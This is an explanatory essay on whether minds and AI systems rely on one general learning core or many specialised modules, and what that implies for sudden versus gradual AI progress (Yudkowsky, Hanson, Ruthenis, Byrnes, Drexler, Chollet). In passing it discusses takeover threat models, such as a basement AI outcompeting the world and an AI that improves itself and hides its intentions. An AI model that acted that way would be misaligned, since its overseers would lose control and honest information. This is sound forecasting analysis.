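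In another experiment, people checked a travel agency's clients against the rule that anyone travelling to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When the rule was in force, 62% chose the logically correct cards. When the story explained that the rule no longer applied, and asked whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway, 15% chose those cards. Most of the others looked for people who had been vaccinated unnecessarily. Sperber and Girotto admit that the cheater theory can explain part of this result, because nobody can cheat on a rule that has lapsed. They think only their theory explains which cards people chose instead.

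They also criticise later experiments in which Cosmides, Tooby and a colleague asked people directly to find possible cheaters. In the critics' own comparison, 68% of people could pick out the right cards for possible cheaters, 73% for gliders (aircraft without engines), and 91% for an arbitrary category, foods that are not Italian. People don't need a special mechanism to find gliders, so their success at finding cheaters on this easier task is weak evidence that they have a special mechanism for finding cheaters.

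The pension result is harder to dismiss, but people often take "if" to mean "if and only if", which is how Sperber and Girotto explain some similar findings. On that reading, the pension rule also forbids pensions for people who haven't worked long enough, so the employers were checking the rule as they understood it.

Language models provide another reason for caution. Natural selection did not give them a cheater detector, but *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that their reasoning also depends on what a problem is about. They may only be reproducing a habit from the human writing they learn from, but a reasoner can evidently acquire this pattern by learning.

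The experiments show that people reason much better about some subjects than others, which is a problem for the view that reasoning is a single, purely logical procedure, but they don't show that the mind has a module for detecting cheaters. Sperber and Girotto's explanation wouldn't help the case for a general core much either, since they attribute understanding what others mean to its own evolved module.

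### Brain damage and specialised regions

Brain injuries can remove one ability and spare another, which suggests that the two don't depend on exactly the same machinery. Neurologists have described people who can no longer recognise faces, see colours or perceive motion, but whose minds otherwise work normally. Other patients lose complex grammar. Researchers have also proposed specialised brain regions for colour, motion, faces and scenes, including a face area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain.

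These regions may be less specialised than they first appeared. The fusiform face area also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area, which neurologists once linked only to producing speech, also helps recognise and sequence actions. So even if damage to a region causes the loss of one skill, that region may also contribute to others.

Most of the clear cases also involve perception or language, where Fodor had already accepted modules. For higher abilities, Cosmides and Tooby contrasted autism with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition. They wrote that some autistic children have a normal IQ but find it hard to infer what other people believe, while children with Williams syndrome can have severe learning difficulties but do this well. Opposite patterns like these are stronger evidence than a single selective loss, which might occur only because the lost ability is harder. But autistic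 people with these difficulties often also have differences in sensory processing and executive control, and problems with reasoning about social exchange come with other social difficulties. The neurological evidence for specialised parts is therefore good for seeing, hearing and speaking, but weak for reasoning.

### How problems reach the right module

In 2000 Fodor raised a further objection to the idea that the mind is made only of modules. If one module handles triangles and another handles squares, some device has to look at each shape and send it to the right module, so it must accept both. If that device is itself a module with a narrow range, something else has to send shapes to it. Fodor concluded that at least one part of the mind must be more general than the modules it serves.

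Clark Barrett, an anthropologist, answered that nothing has to send information to the right module. Enzymes in a cell share a pool of molecules, and each binds only to those that fit it. Modules could likewise share a pool of information, and each could pick out what matches its template. Barrett and Kurzban give a simpler example in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006). Light and sound reach both the eyes and the ears, but eyes respond only to light and ears only to sound.

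The reply works if an input has some feature that a module can recognise. Light is easy to tell from sound, but an unfair bargain can look much like a fair one. Sperber and Girotto point out that a cheater detector could not start on the card puzzle until some other process had interpreted the story, including who had agreed to what. The pool also has to hold information in a form that many modules can use. Barrett's design has no central dispatcher, but it still needs some general-purpose parts.

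A related difficulty is that people combine ideas from different domains in a single thought, such as a plan to repair a roof before the in-laws visit. Carruthers suggested that language combines these ideas, because a sentence can include words about any subject. If so, language would be a specialised system that also performed some functions of a general core.

### Modules defined by what they do

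Barrett and Kurzban think many objections to massive modularity assume Fodor's definition of a module, which defenders of the theory no longer use. Barrett and Kurzban define a module by its function, as a mechanism that evolved to do a particular job and accepts information only in certain forms. A module need not be automatic, and it can be specialised without being sealed off from the rest of the mind, just as an internet search engine is highly specialised but has access to the whole web.

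This definition is broad. The logical rule that derives "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" works on any subject, but Barrett and Kurzban still call it specialised because it accepts only statements of that form. They also consider working memory specialised. It can hold information about faces, cars or quantum mechanics, but it has parts for sounds and images, among others, and they think its function is to integrate information.

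Chiappe and MacDonald argue that working memory is also the leading candidate for the general core. So one side can call it a module and the other can call it the core of general intelligence, even when they agree about what it does. The two sides can still disagree about how many mechanisms there are and how much of our thinking depends on the few with the widest range.

Some philosophers think the looser definition is too broad. *Back to the Fodor-modules* calls it uninformative and defends Fodor's original criteria. Barrett and Kurzban reply that a claim about a particular module still makes predictions, because it specifies which information should affect the result. That seems a fair defence of individual proposals, such as a cheater detector. But when the definition is broad enough to include working memory, saying that the whole mind is modular doesn't rule out much. An AI developer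 couldn't tell from it whether to expect ten important parts or ten thousand.

### Specialised parts that people learn

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, accepts that adults have specialised mechanisms, but argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that children build many of them by learning from other people. She calls these mechanisms gadgets and thinks they include imitation, understanding other minds and language. She had earlier opposed the idea of the mind as a Swiss Army knife with a blade for each problem our ancestors faced. Scientific American's *Evolution Did Not Snap the Brain Together like LEGOS* reports that she preferred to compare the mind to the human hand, which can strip the spines from a fruit or express an emotion in Thai dance.

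Reading is her clearest example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read. Cosmides and Tooby themselves say that even fairly simple evolutionary changes can take tens of thousands of years, so natural selection can't have built a reading module. But practised readers have something very like one. They read quickly, and so automatically that they can't look at a familiar word without taking in its meaning. In literate people, a patch of the visual system on the left side of the brain responds strongly to written words, and damage there can leave someone able to speak and write but hardly able to read.

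Reading, like algebra, becomes automatic with practice. A child who already recognises objects and understands speech learns from an adult which marks go with which sounds, and eventually she recognises whole words at a glance. Barrett and Kurzban suggest that reading uses older systems for identifying objects. But the child didn't inherit a mechanism for reading, and she would never have acquired one in a culture without writing.

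Heyes thinks genes contribute more general advantages, such as a friendlier temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and stronger learning and memory. This is part of a wider theory that culture explains much of the difference between humans and apes. Her account is less convincing for language than for reading, because children in all cultures learn to speak on much the same schedule, with single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24.

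What specialised parts imply about AI depends heavily on whether they are innate or learned. If understanding objects, people and language each required a mechanism that evolution took millions of years to refine, developers might have to design a substitute for every one of them, and progress would probably come a piece at a time. But if a child can build these mechanisms with general learning abilities and some teaching, a machine might too. Developers would then need a good enough learner and suitable training material, but they would not have to design the parts or even know how many there were. Researchers can examine trained networks to see whether they do develop specialised parts.

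Learned parts could still arrive slowly. Someone who can read English can't automatically read music, and a machine might need separate training for each skill. The pace would then depend on how much training material each skill required and how much learning carried over from one skill to the next. Machines have one advantage over children, who each have to learn to read from the beginning. Once a network has learned a skill, developers can copy its parameters to as many machines as they can afford to run.

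## The case that one architectural insight could bring a sudden jump

Even if the human mind has a general core, AI progress could be gradual. Someone who expects a jump also has to believe that one team could find the design of such a core, that nobody has found it yet, and that an AI with this design would quickly learn whatever it didn't know. Yudkowsky defended all three beliefs in 2011. Thane Ruthenis and Steven Byrnes have since adapted the case to a world with language models.

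### Yudkowsky's six reasons

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson listed six reasons that Yudkowsky gave for thinking that very powerful insights into the design of minds remain undiscovered:

1. Human mental abilities share a strong general factor.
2. Human reasoning fails in many specific ways.
3. Humans have completely dominated chimpanzees.
4. Chimpanzees can't work as scientists in human society.
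5. People invented science, which then allowed progress in many different fields.
6. Researchers who work on general AI concentrate on architecture and share little content.

The general factor and the comparisons with chimpanzees are the most direct evidence about the structure of the mind. If people shared a single mechanism that worked better in some than in others, one would expect a general factor, though Hanson replied that other processes could produce the same correlations.

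Yudkowsky argued that evolution had only about five million years to turn the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans into a human, which he thought was too short a time to build complex new machinery. Brain scans show nearly the same areas in both species, though some are larger in humans. He concluded that a small change in design must have greatly increased what the brain could do. He compared this to dialling a telephone number, where getting 90% of the digits right still doesn't reach the person. Hanson attributed the difference between humans and chimpanzees to culture instead.

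The failings of human reasoning bear on how much room there is for improvement. Yudkowsky took failures on tasks like the Wason selection task, a card puzzle that most people get wrong, as a sign that the brain is badly designed. Hanson answered that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, and that it isn't clear how much these errors hurt people in real decisions. Either way, the errors are little evidence of whether the mind has one main part or thousands, because both kinds of mind could reason badly.

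Yudkowsky used science to illustrate what he called a "master trick" for producing content. Chemists and biologists did not each have to invent the experimental method, and once they had it they developed their own specialised skills fairly quickly. Hanson thought people had probably tried similar things many times before, in communities too small for it to work. The example supports the idea that one general method can speed up learning in many fields. But it is weak evidence for an undiscovered architecture, because science is itself learned content and the method spread among people whose brains had not changed.

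The last reason, that AI projects share little with each other, is weaker now than when Yudkowsky gave it. In his published debate with Hanson, he compared the projects to species that exchange genes only among themselves, because they wrote most of their own code. Today most developers of large language models use the same basic architecture and train on much of the same public text.

From what cognitive scientists already understood, Yudkowsky also guessed that AI needed about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on probability and causation. He was sure that the number was neither one nor a thousand. Later in the debate he said that one or two architectural insights might be enough for an AI in a basement to outcompete the world. The two figures are compatible if most of the ten become public knowledge and one team finds the last one or two by itself.

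### How a lead in architecture becomes a lead in content

Yudkowsky thought that an AI built in a basement could make up for its initial lack of knowledge, because a better general method would speed up everything it had to learn. A better way of learning would help it with medical scans, tax law and chemistry, whereas a better technique for spotting tumours would help only with scans.

The gains compound if knowledge also makes it easier to learn more. Suppose that two AIs start out with the same knowledge, and that one doubles it every nine days and the other every ten. After 90 days the faster AI knows twice as much as the slower one. After 900 days it knows about a thousand times as much. A small difference in architecture has become an enormous difference in content, even though neither AI has changed its own design. (If they also redesigned themselves, there would be an intelligence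 explosion on top of this.)

To overtake the whole world in a few weeks, as in the basement scenario, an AI would need a very large advantage in learning speed. If it began with a millionth of the world's knowledge, it would have to double what it knew about 20 times to catch up, or once every 34 hours to do so in four weeks. These numbers are only an illustration, because knowledge is not really a single quantity and some of it comes only from slow experiments. If the AI's advantage were only 10%, rivals would have years to copy the insight.

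Yudkowsky thought a very large advantage was realistic because humans, he argued, had already gained one over natural selection. They can produce in hours the kind of content that it took millions of years to produce. He also pointed out that an AI could read the internet instead of rediscovering what people already knew. Language models have since learned a great deal this way, but several companies have trained them on that text, so no single team has had exclusive use of it.

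### Intelligence as all or nothing

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) presents an all-or-nothing view of general intelligence. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue.) Ruthenis's main analogy is Turing-completeness, a concept from computer science. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation any other computer can, given enough time and memory.

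The boundary can be very sharp. Suppose a simple programming language requires the number of repetitions to be fixed before each loop starts. Many useful programs can be written in it, but some computations are impossible. Adding one instruction, "repeat until this condition is true", lets the language express every possible computation.

Ruthenis added a second analogy, with probability theory. A few reasonable requirements for handling uncertainty lead to a single set of rules, and anyone who breaks the rules will reason badly. So perhaps there is only one way to be generally intelligent too. His argument then goes roughly like this:

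1. People can form concepts for practically anything. They see a series of chess moves as a strategy, or a crowd of traders as a market, and can use pen and paper when a problem is too big to hold in mind.
2. Every agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to simplify the world, and it can't know in advance which concepts it will need.
3. So any generally capable agent needs the same open-ended ability to form concepts that people have.
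4. A system either has this ability or lacks it.

The analogy shows that a small addition can remove a limit on what a system can do in principle. At least in computation, then, a large difference in ability doesn't have to come from a large number of parts.

But a computer can be Turing-complete and still be slow. With unlimited memory and time, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program that a modern data centre runs. Engineers built the first general-purpose electronic computers in the 1940s, and computers have become more useful since then mainly through greater speed, more memory and better software. If general intelligence is similar, an AI could cross the threshold and then improve gradually for decades.

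Being able to run any program is also different from being able to find the one you need. A clerk who follows written instructions perfectly can carry out any computation, given enough paper, but may still be a poor scientist. The ability to form useful concepts seems to come in degrees, even among people, so the analogy gives little support to the fourth step.

The threshold could also be very low. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay pointed out that some extremely simple systems are Turing-complete, including a computer with only one instruction and a row of cells that change according to the state of their neighbours. The commenter wondered whether neural networks from about 1995 had already crossed the equivalent threshold for thought. If they had, crossing it could not cause a future jump.

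Ruthenis accepted that a general core might start out weak, either because it had little computing power or because the rest of the system often overrode it. He noted that humans with modern-sized brains spent thousands of years as hunter-gatherers before they built civilisations. He still expected a sudden jump, because developers already give language models vast amounts of computing power and training. If a general core formed inside such a system, it might go from weak to superhuman within a few steps of a single training run. His forecast therefore depends as much on the core having unused resources to draw on as on the claim that generality is all or nothing.

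Ruthenis thought that the language models of 2023 had a huge amount of crystallised intelligence but no fluid intelligence. If you told one that a nonsense word stood for −1 and asked it to add 3, it would answer 2. He suggested that it was putting new values into a template from its training, and that it did everything else the same way with more abstract templates. But he admitted that an advanced system without a general core could look just like one with a weak core. His impression that the models had no truly new ideas was based on those of early 2023, so it is little evidence about the much stronger ones that have followed.

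The commenter asked Ruthenis what he would expect to see if there were no threshold. He answered that animals would have more varied kinds of intelligence, including some that people couldn't understand. We might watch an octopus repeatedly succeed through a series of actions that made no sense to us. In fact, people seem able to work out why any animal does what it does. This is evidence that human understanding is very broad, but we would see the same thing if humans were simply far ahead on a continuous scale.

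### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that language models don't have it, and that somebody will eventually find it. His case for a sudden jump doesn't need an all-or-nothing threshold.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, with about 100 million copies of a unit with roughly six layers. The same brain design has produced farming, computers and rockets, although evolution prepared it for none of them. Nobody knows how the cortex works, and the dozens of proposed theories contradict one another. If one of them were correct and complete, he argues, somebody could use it to build a simulation that did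 everything the cortex does, with help from a few connected parts of the brain. Nobody has done this, so he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

This is a good argument that people have more to learn about learning, but a weaker argument that the answer is simple. Byrnes points out, as Yudkowsky did in 2011, that the brain's design has to fit in the genome. Yudkowsky put the genome at 750 megabytes and thought at least 90% of it was junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes for the whole body. But 75 megabytes is enough for more than a million lines of code, far more than the core of a program that trains a language model needs, so the brain's design could fit in the genome and still be complicated.

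Researchers may already have found much of what makes the cortex powerful. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* cited Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If Millidge is right, the missing algorithm may be more like existing ones than Byrnes thinks.

### Why he expects it to arrive suddenly

Byrnes thinks that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation makes them useful early, but he expects it to limit how far they can go beyond what people already know. Children don't depend on imitation in the same way. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had not grown up with a grammatical language created a sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes doubts that a language model would invent grammar if its training data contained none.

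An AI that worked like the brain would have to build up its understanding from nothing. Most people would ignore it until it could do something that language models couldn't, and by that time, Byrnes argues, the hard part would be over. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but little extra work to go far beyond it. He makes some unusually specific predictions:

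- Language models will never become superintelligent, whatever further training or tools developers add.
- One consumer graphics card will be enough to train an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person.
- After this kind of AI first does something impressive, researchers will need only 0 to 30 person-years of work to make it superintelligent.
- It will go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and perhaps in a single training run.
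- This will probably happen 5 to 25 years after 2025, though he is much less confident about the date.

He expects the jump even if AI contributes nothing to AI research. He thinks an AI good enough to speed up the research would already have the general ability that matters, so a feedback loop would only shorten an already short period.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have developed them many years earlier. He cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. These give his case little support, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year looking for a better suitcase. His comparison with hard mathematical problems is stronger, because a short proof can take a very long time to find.

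One of the longest replies to the essay argues that somebody would build a weaker version first. That version might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, but a company with a large data centre could make it useful, perhaps by combining it with a language model. The reply also points out that a simple idea can take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but researchers needed many years to work it out.

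Evidence from the board game Go supports both sides. According to the reply, the self-taught program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to beyond the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. But Go programs in general took many years to get from ordinary human ability to the top. Byrnes's forecast makes sense if researchers get the new algorithm almost right before anyone notices it, but if they have to improve it through many separate training runs, people will probably see the jump coming.

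### The argument in 2026, and what would count against it

Other researchers also think an important idea is missing. Yann LeCun said before he left Meta that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks AI has returned to an "age of research" after five years in which scale mattered most. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes both men. Neither remark implies a sudden jump, because a new idea could take years to produce results.

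In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes quotes three estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every six to eight months. A popular explanation is that researchers keep finding small improvements, which would suggest that the next kind of AI will improve in small steps too. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he calls this explanation somewhat misleading. He thinks that, to the extent it is true, it reflects how heavily language models rely on data and computing power, which wouldn't apply to an AI that worked like the brain. This defends his forecast against one objection, but it also means that we can learn little from the history of language models about whether the jump he predicts will happen.

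Byrnes's claim about the limits of language models is easier to test. He says they will never be able to start a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He also expects them to remain research tools, like programming software or a search engine, and not to become independent researchers. If a language model built such a company or became an independent researcher, he would be wrong. Higher benchmark scores alone wouldn't contradict him, because he expects language models to keep getting better.

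The prediction of a sudden jump needs a separate test, because Byrnes could be right that an important idea is missing but wrong that finding it would bring a jump. That would be the case if somebody discovered an algorithm like the one in the cortex, but the first systems to use it needed a large data centre and then spent five years as useful but unremarkable products.

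## The case that AI will improve by accumulating many tools

Robin Hanson expects AI to become extremely capable, mainly because it will hold a vast amount of content and run on a lot of hardware. In *Debating Yudkowsky* he gave five reasons to think that powerful architectural insights are rare.

Research finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Innovations that help with a wide range of tasks are rarer, and they usually need many smaller ones to make them work. Intelligence covers every mental task, so a single innovation that greatly improved all of it would be an extreme case of such a broad innovation.

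The second concerns the appearance of humans, farming and industry, which Hanson considers the three most disruptive changes in history. He argues that whatever first set humans apart made the number of people the world could support grow faster, rather than immediately making it much larger, and that farming and industry did the same. He infers that all three worked by spreading innovations faster, so any change in the brain must have mattered mainly because it helped people learn from each other.

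His other three reasons come from AI itself. First, older researchers told one another that new architectures nearly always rearrange old ones. Second, Douglas Lenat had built Eurisko, a program that used rules of thumb to find better rules of thumb. Yudkowsky admired its architecture more than any other, but Lenat concluded from it that AI's main problem was a lack of knowledge, and he then built Cyc. Third, most successes had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, or when a team combined many small contributions, as IBM did with Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

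The arguments from AI are weaker than the one from innovation in general. A rearrangement of old ideas can still matter a great deal, and the transformer was largely that. Hanson admitted that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and wondered whether Lenat had chosen the wrong content. The point about hardware supports gradual progress but not the idea that intelligence has many parts, because a single general method run on bigger and bigger computers would produce the same record of progress.

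### The value of specific tools

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson applies the same reasoning to tools, by which he means anything that helps with a task, including skills and methods. A nurse uses a few general tools, such as reading and arithmetic, and many specific ones, such as knowing how to find a vein. Hanson thinks most of the total value lies in the specific tools, both in what people learn at school and at work and in what gives one company an advantage over another. He sees no reason for intelligence to be different.

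Hanson suspects that people who disagree are thinking of someone like John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his speed and range. They assume that von Neumann was better at about five basic things, not at 100,000 small ones. Physics and mathematics encourage this way of thinking, because a few simple ideas explain so much in those fields. Hanson thinks a better guide is organisms and firms, which compete by getting many small things right.

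According to Hanson, the sizes of tools and innovations follow a power law, with many small ones and a few very large ones. In a standard power law, the most valuable fraction p of innovations provides a share p^(1 − 1/a) of the total value, so where most of the value lies depends on a, which is larger when big innovations are rarer. If a is 2, the top 1% of innovations provide 10% of the value. If a is 1.16, at which 20% of causes produce 80% of effects, the top 1% provide 53%. Hanson's argument requires a distribution something like the first. His evidence includes counts of academic citations and the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800, where the biggest jumps add up to a small part of the total improvement.

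He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but he thought it was no bigger than other lumps in 70 years of computing. He said his mind could be changed by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system's performance, and especially by evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

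The number of pieces also affects how much warning people would get. Suppose AI needs only one discovery, which is equally likely to come in any year, and the average wait is 200 years. The chance that it comes next year is 1 in 200. Now suppose AI needs 100 discoveries, one after another, with an average wait of two years for each. The average total is still 200 years, but short and long waits partly cancel out, so the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) falls from 200 years to 20. The chance of finishing in the next five years is practically zero.

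Hanson used reasoning like this to argue that AI was unlikely to arrive surprisingly early, and in 2019 he thought it was at least a century away. The calculation assumes that discoveries keep coming at the old rate. He acknowledged that past experience would no longer be relevant if the conditions of research changed, and a large increase in money or computing power could shorten all 100 waits at once.

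### Why one team could not do it alone

Hanson argues most directly against a sudden lead in his Overcoming Bias review of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom describes a project whose AI starts below the level of a single person and soon overtakes all of humanity. Hanson says the project would have to improve software faster than the rest of the world put together, and he can't see how it would. Everyone else is trying to improve software too, and they sell each other the results. A project that keeps its improvements secret stops others from copying them but also gives up the revenue it needs to grow.

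He thinks a system that does well at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. Suppose a program has 1,000 modules that each use an equal share of its running time. If a team makes one module ten times faster, the whole program runs only about 0.1% faster. To make the whole program ten times faster, the team has to improve all 1,000. At 20 modules a year, that takes one team 50 years, while 100 teams sharing their work could finish in six months.

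In the posts he and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson had already imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools all help to improve one another. The company keeps them for its own use. The nearest real example he found was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s and used its own inventions to invent more. The inventions changed computing, but mostly after other people had adopted and developed them.

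Hanson compares the idea of a lone project to what somebody in the year 1000 might imagine after hearing that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop, but industry needed thousands of inventions, and people in thousands of places.

A commenter on the review objected that the biggest changes sometimes come from reorganising what already exists. The shipping container was only a metal box, but it transformed world trade. It is a poor example of a sudden lead, though, because after the first container voyage in the United States in 1956, ports spent many years building cranes and agreeing on standard sizes.

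The 1,000-module example assumes that people have to improve each module separately, whereas Yudkowsky expected that a better way of learning would improve them all at once. Hanson replies that there isn't much to discover about learning in general, so a project would have to get better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. He also says that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. But those years ended in the early 1990s, before anybody could train a large neural network on a large part of the internet. This is probably the weakest step in his argument, and most of the conclusion depends on it.

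### The brain as a toolbox

If intelligence is a collection of specific tools, Hanson has to explain how people can do so many things that evolution never prepared them for. His answer, in another post on Overcoming Bias, starts with single-celled organisms. A cell lives by turning whatever materials are around it into the ones it needs, using enzymes that each speed up particular chemical reactions. Cells that can live in many environments tend to carry a large set of enzymes, many of which they don't currently need. Maintaining the extra enzymes uses resources, but when the environment changes, the cell can often survive by using a new combination of enzymes it already has.

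Spare parts also make it easier to evolve. Hanson describes a toy problem in which simple logic gates connect four inputs to four outputs, and evolution changes the gates and wires at random. With 16 gates, many different circuits do the same job, so evolution can change a circuit a great deal without breaking it and eventually come across something new. With four gates, it mostly gets stuck. (Hanson also says that four gates are enough for every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. That can't be right, because there are about 18 quintillion mappings and fewer than 5 quadrillion ways to wire four two-input gates. The point about spare parts doesn't depend on it.)

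Hanson suggests that the brain is more like the cell than the skeleton, which has no spare bones and adapts slowly. The brain would have an extra-large set of mental modules that can connect in many ways, and some simple general methods for searching through the combinations. Evolution does some of the searching, individuals do some as they learn, and cultures do the rest. He thinks this would explain why people use less of the brain for a task as they get better at it, and why some people do surprisingly well after losing half of it.

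It would also explain how a modest increase in tools could make a brain much more flexible. There are 120 ways to choose three tools from a set of ten, but 161,700 ways to choose three from a set of 100. Most of these combinations will be useless, so a brain with more tools also needs a good way to find the useful ones. A search method that works on any combination of tools is general-purpose machinery. Hanson assumes that this method is simple and that most of the power comes from the tools. Someone who believes in a general core could accept nearly everything else in his account and say that the search method is the core.

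Hanson concludes that if there is no grand theory to find, people will have to keep collecting better tools, and AI will improve fairly continuously. He allows two exceptions. A few tools may be much bigger than the others, and some important jobs may become possible only when a machine has enough tools, so steady accumulation can still lead to a sudden change. He thinks something like this happened to our ancestors, who gradually acquired enough tools to copy one another reliably, at which point culture took off.

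### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed that very capable AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single mind. He called this "comprehensive AI services". A service is anything an AI system does for a user or for another system, such as translating a letter or recognising a face in a photograph. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones.

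One can picture all possible tasks as points on a map, with similar tasks close together. The system locates each request on the map and passes it to the nearest suitable service. If no suitable service is nearby, the request goes to a service that builds new ones. Together, the services can then learn to do anything a general AI could do, without any single service having to learn it all.

Drexler distinguishes learning from competence. People learn and act with the same brain, but AI developers usually train a system first and release it afterwards. A translation program doesn't need to know how to design translation programs. Even with a general learning algorithm, somebody still has to provide the time, data and computing power to learn each skill. Drexler also distinguishes a narrow task from narrow knowledge. An excellent translator might need to know a lot of chemistry and history,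 even if it only translates.

*How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) distinguishes Drexler's argument from Hanson's, although their conclusions sound similar. Hanson argues that innovations come in small pieces, while Drexler argues that the tasks we give to AI systems can come in small pieces. Drexler thinks this would make AI safer, because a system that only translates has little reason to take over the world.

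Either Drexler or Hanson could be right while the other is wrong. If somebody discovered a brilliant training method and used it to produce 1,000 narrow services in a month, Drexler would be right about tasks, but Hanson would be wrong about innovation. If thousands of small improvements by many companies gradually produced a single program that could do almost any office job, Hanson would be right and Drexler would be wrong.

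Drexler's view doesn't imply slow progress. He expects AI to take over AI research tasks bit by bit, which would speed up the research. This would be an intelligence explosion spread across many systems, and he says his model makes no assumption about its pace. He also warns that some dangers could arrive sooner than people expect.

Hanson's post quotes several critics of Drexler. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that in deep learning, one system trained on a whole task had repeatedly beaten systems that engineers assembled from separate parts. He expected services to come first, because they need less computing power, and a single general agent to outperform them later. Another critic argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that merging services would be more efficient if many of them need the same abilities.

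Hanson replied with an argument from the economics of firms. A firm usually gains from making something itself only when the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract, and otherwise it does better to buy it. This is a reason to doubt Marx and Engels's expectation that capitalism would produce a few giant monopolies. Hanson expects AI systems to follow the same pattern as firms, and he notes that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of internal structure.

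So far, the evidence from language models has mostly supported Shah's view. The same model can translate a letter, correct a program and explain a contract, partly because a company that has trained a general model can adapt it to a new task cheaply. Companies still sell specialised products and connect models to search engines and other tools, as Drexler expected, but many of those products are built on the same few general models.

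### Chollet's argument from specialisation

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued more radically in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, humans and octopuses are each good at being what they are, and a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, a method that expects patterns to continue does well only on problems where they do.

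Chollet also argued that a brain is only one part of what makes a person capable. People also depend on their bodies, their upbringing, and the books, tools and institutions that earlier generations left them. Even an extraordinarily clever brain could therefore achieve only a limited amount by itself. Hanson takes a similar view of what a lone project could achieve.

Yudkowsky published a reply within weeks, pointing out that the theorem averages over all conceivable worlds, nearly all of which are random noise. Our world has stable laws, so a mind that expects regularity can do well at a huge variety of problems. Humans are also good at far more things than chimpanzees are, including many that none of our ancestors did. This seems enough to answer the argument from the theorem. Chollet's point about octopuses does show that every mind is better suited to some problems than to others, but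 not how wide a range of problems one mechanism can handle.

Chollet has since become much more interested in generality. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it already knew and how much it had practised. By this definition, a program that plays superb chess after millions of games is very skilled but may not be very intelligent. He still thought human intelligence was general only across the kinds of task that humans face. To measure progress, he created ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing and must work out the rule.

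Chollet later suggested that the world is built from a fairly small number of patterns that recur in new combinations, and that an intelligent system collects and recombines these patterns. In 2025 he and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop announced Ndea, a company that aims to build AI that learns by writing small programs. Chollet's recent view, like Hanson's, includes a collection of tools, but he is looking for the general mechanism that acquires and combines them.

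### What Hanson says about language models

In 2022 and 2023, Hanson discussed what large models mean for his argument with Yudkowsky. He now writes mostly about how cultures change, but he still sometimes writes about AI, as in his September 2026 post *Don't Other AIs*.

In *Foom Update* (2022), he wrote that recent systems performed impressively on a wide range of tasks, using fairly simple architectures, very large data sets and enormous numbers of parameters. He thought they slightly favoured his side. They did practically nothing to improve themselves, and the best was not much better than the second or third best, which he took as weak evidence against a future in which one system is far ahead of the others. But he conceded that they suggested "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", though not obviously more than in earlier AI.

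Most of this is about whether one AI will take over the world by improving itself. Whether intelligence consists of many separate tools is a different question, and the same systems fit Hanson's view on it less well, because one training procedure gives a model many different skills. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom* thinks Hanson's view implied that deep learning couldn't work at all. That is too harsh, since Hanson said in 2011 that future AI would get its abilities mainly from content and computing power, and language models need immense amounts of both. But he also admired the hand-built Cyc and didn't expect a simple general method to collect so much knowledge automatically.

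In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) described the new chatbots as especially unlike the AI that people fear, which would improve itself, have very broad abilities and hide its intentions. He again predicted much faster economic growth, after a transition that would last about a decade and probably begin within a few centuries. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that past growth has been fairly steady because innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy".

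Hanson also makes a larger concession in the 2023 post than the one about architecture. He wrote that the appearance of humans, farming and industry probably each came from a single underlying innovation. He stressed that these were the three biggest innovations in history, and that large parts of the world grew together each time. He therefore accepts that one innovation can change how fast everything else improves, but denies that a single team could keep the benefit to itself.

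## The case for one general learner that improves gradually

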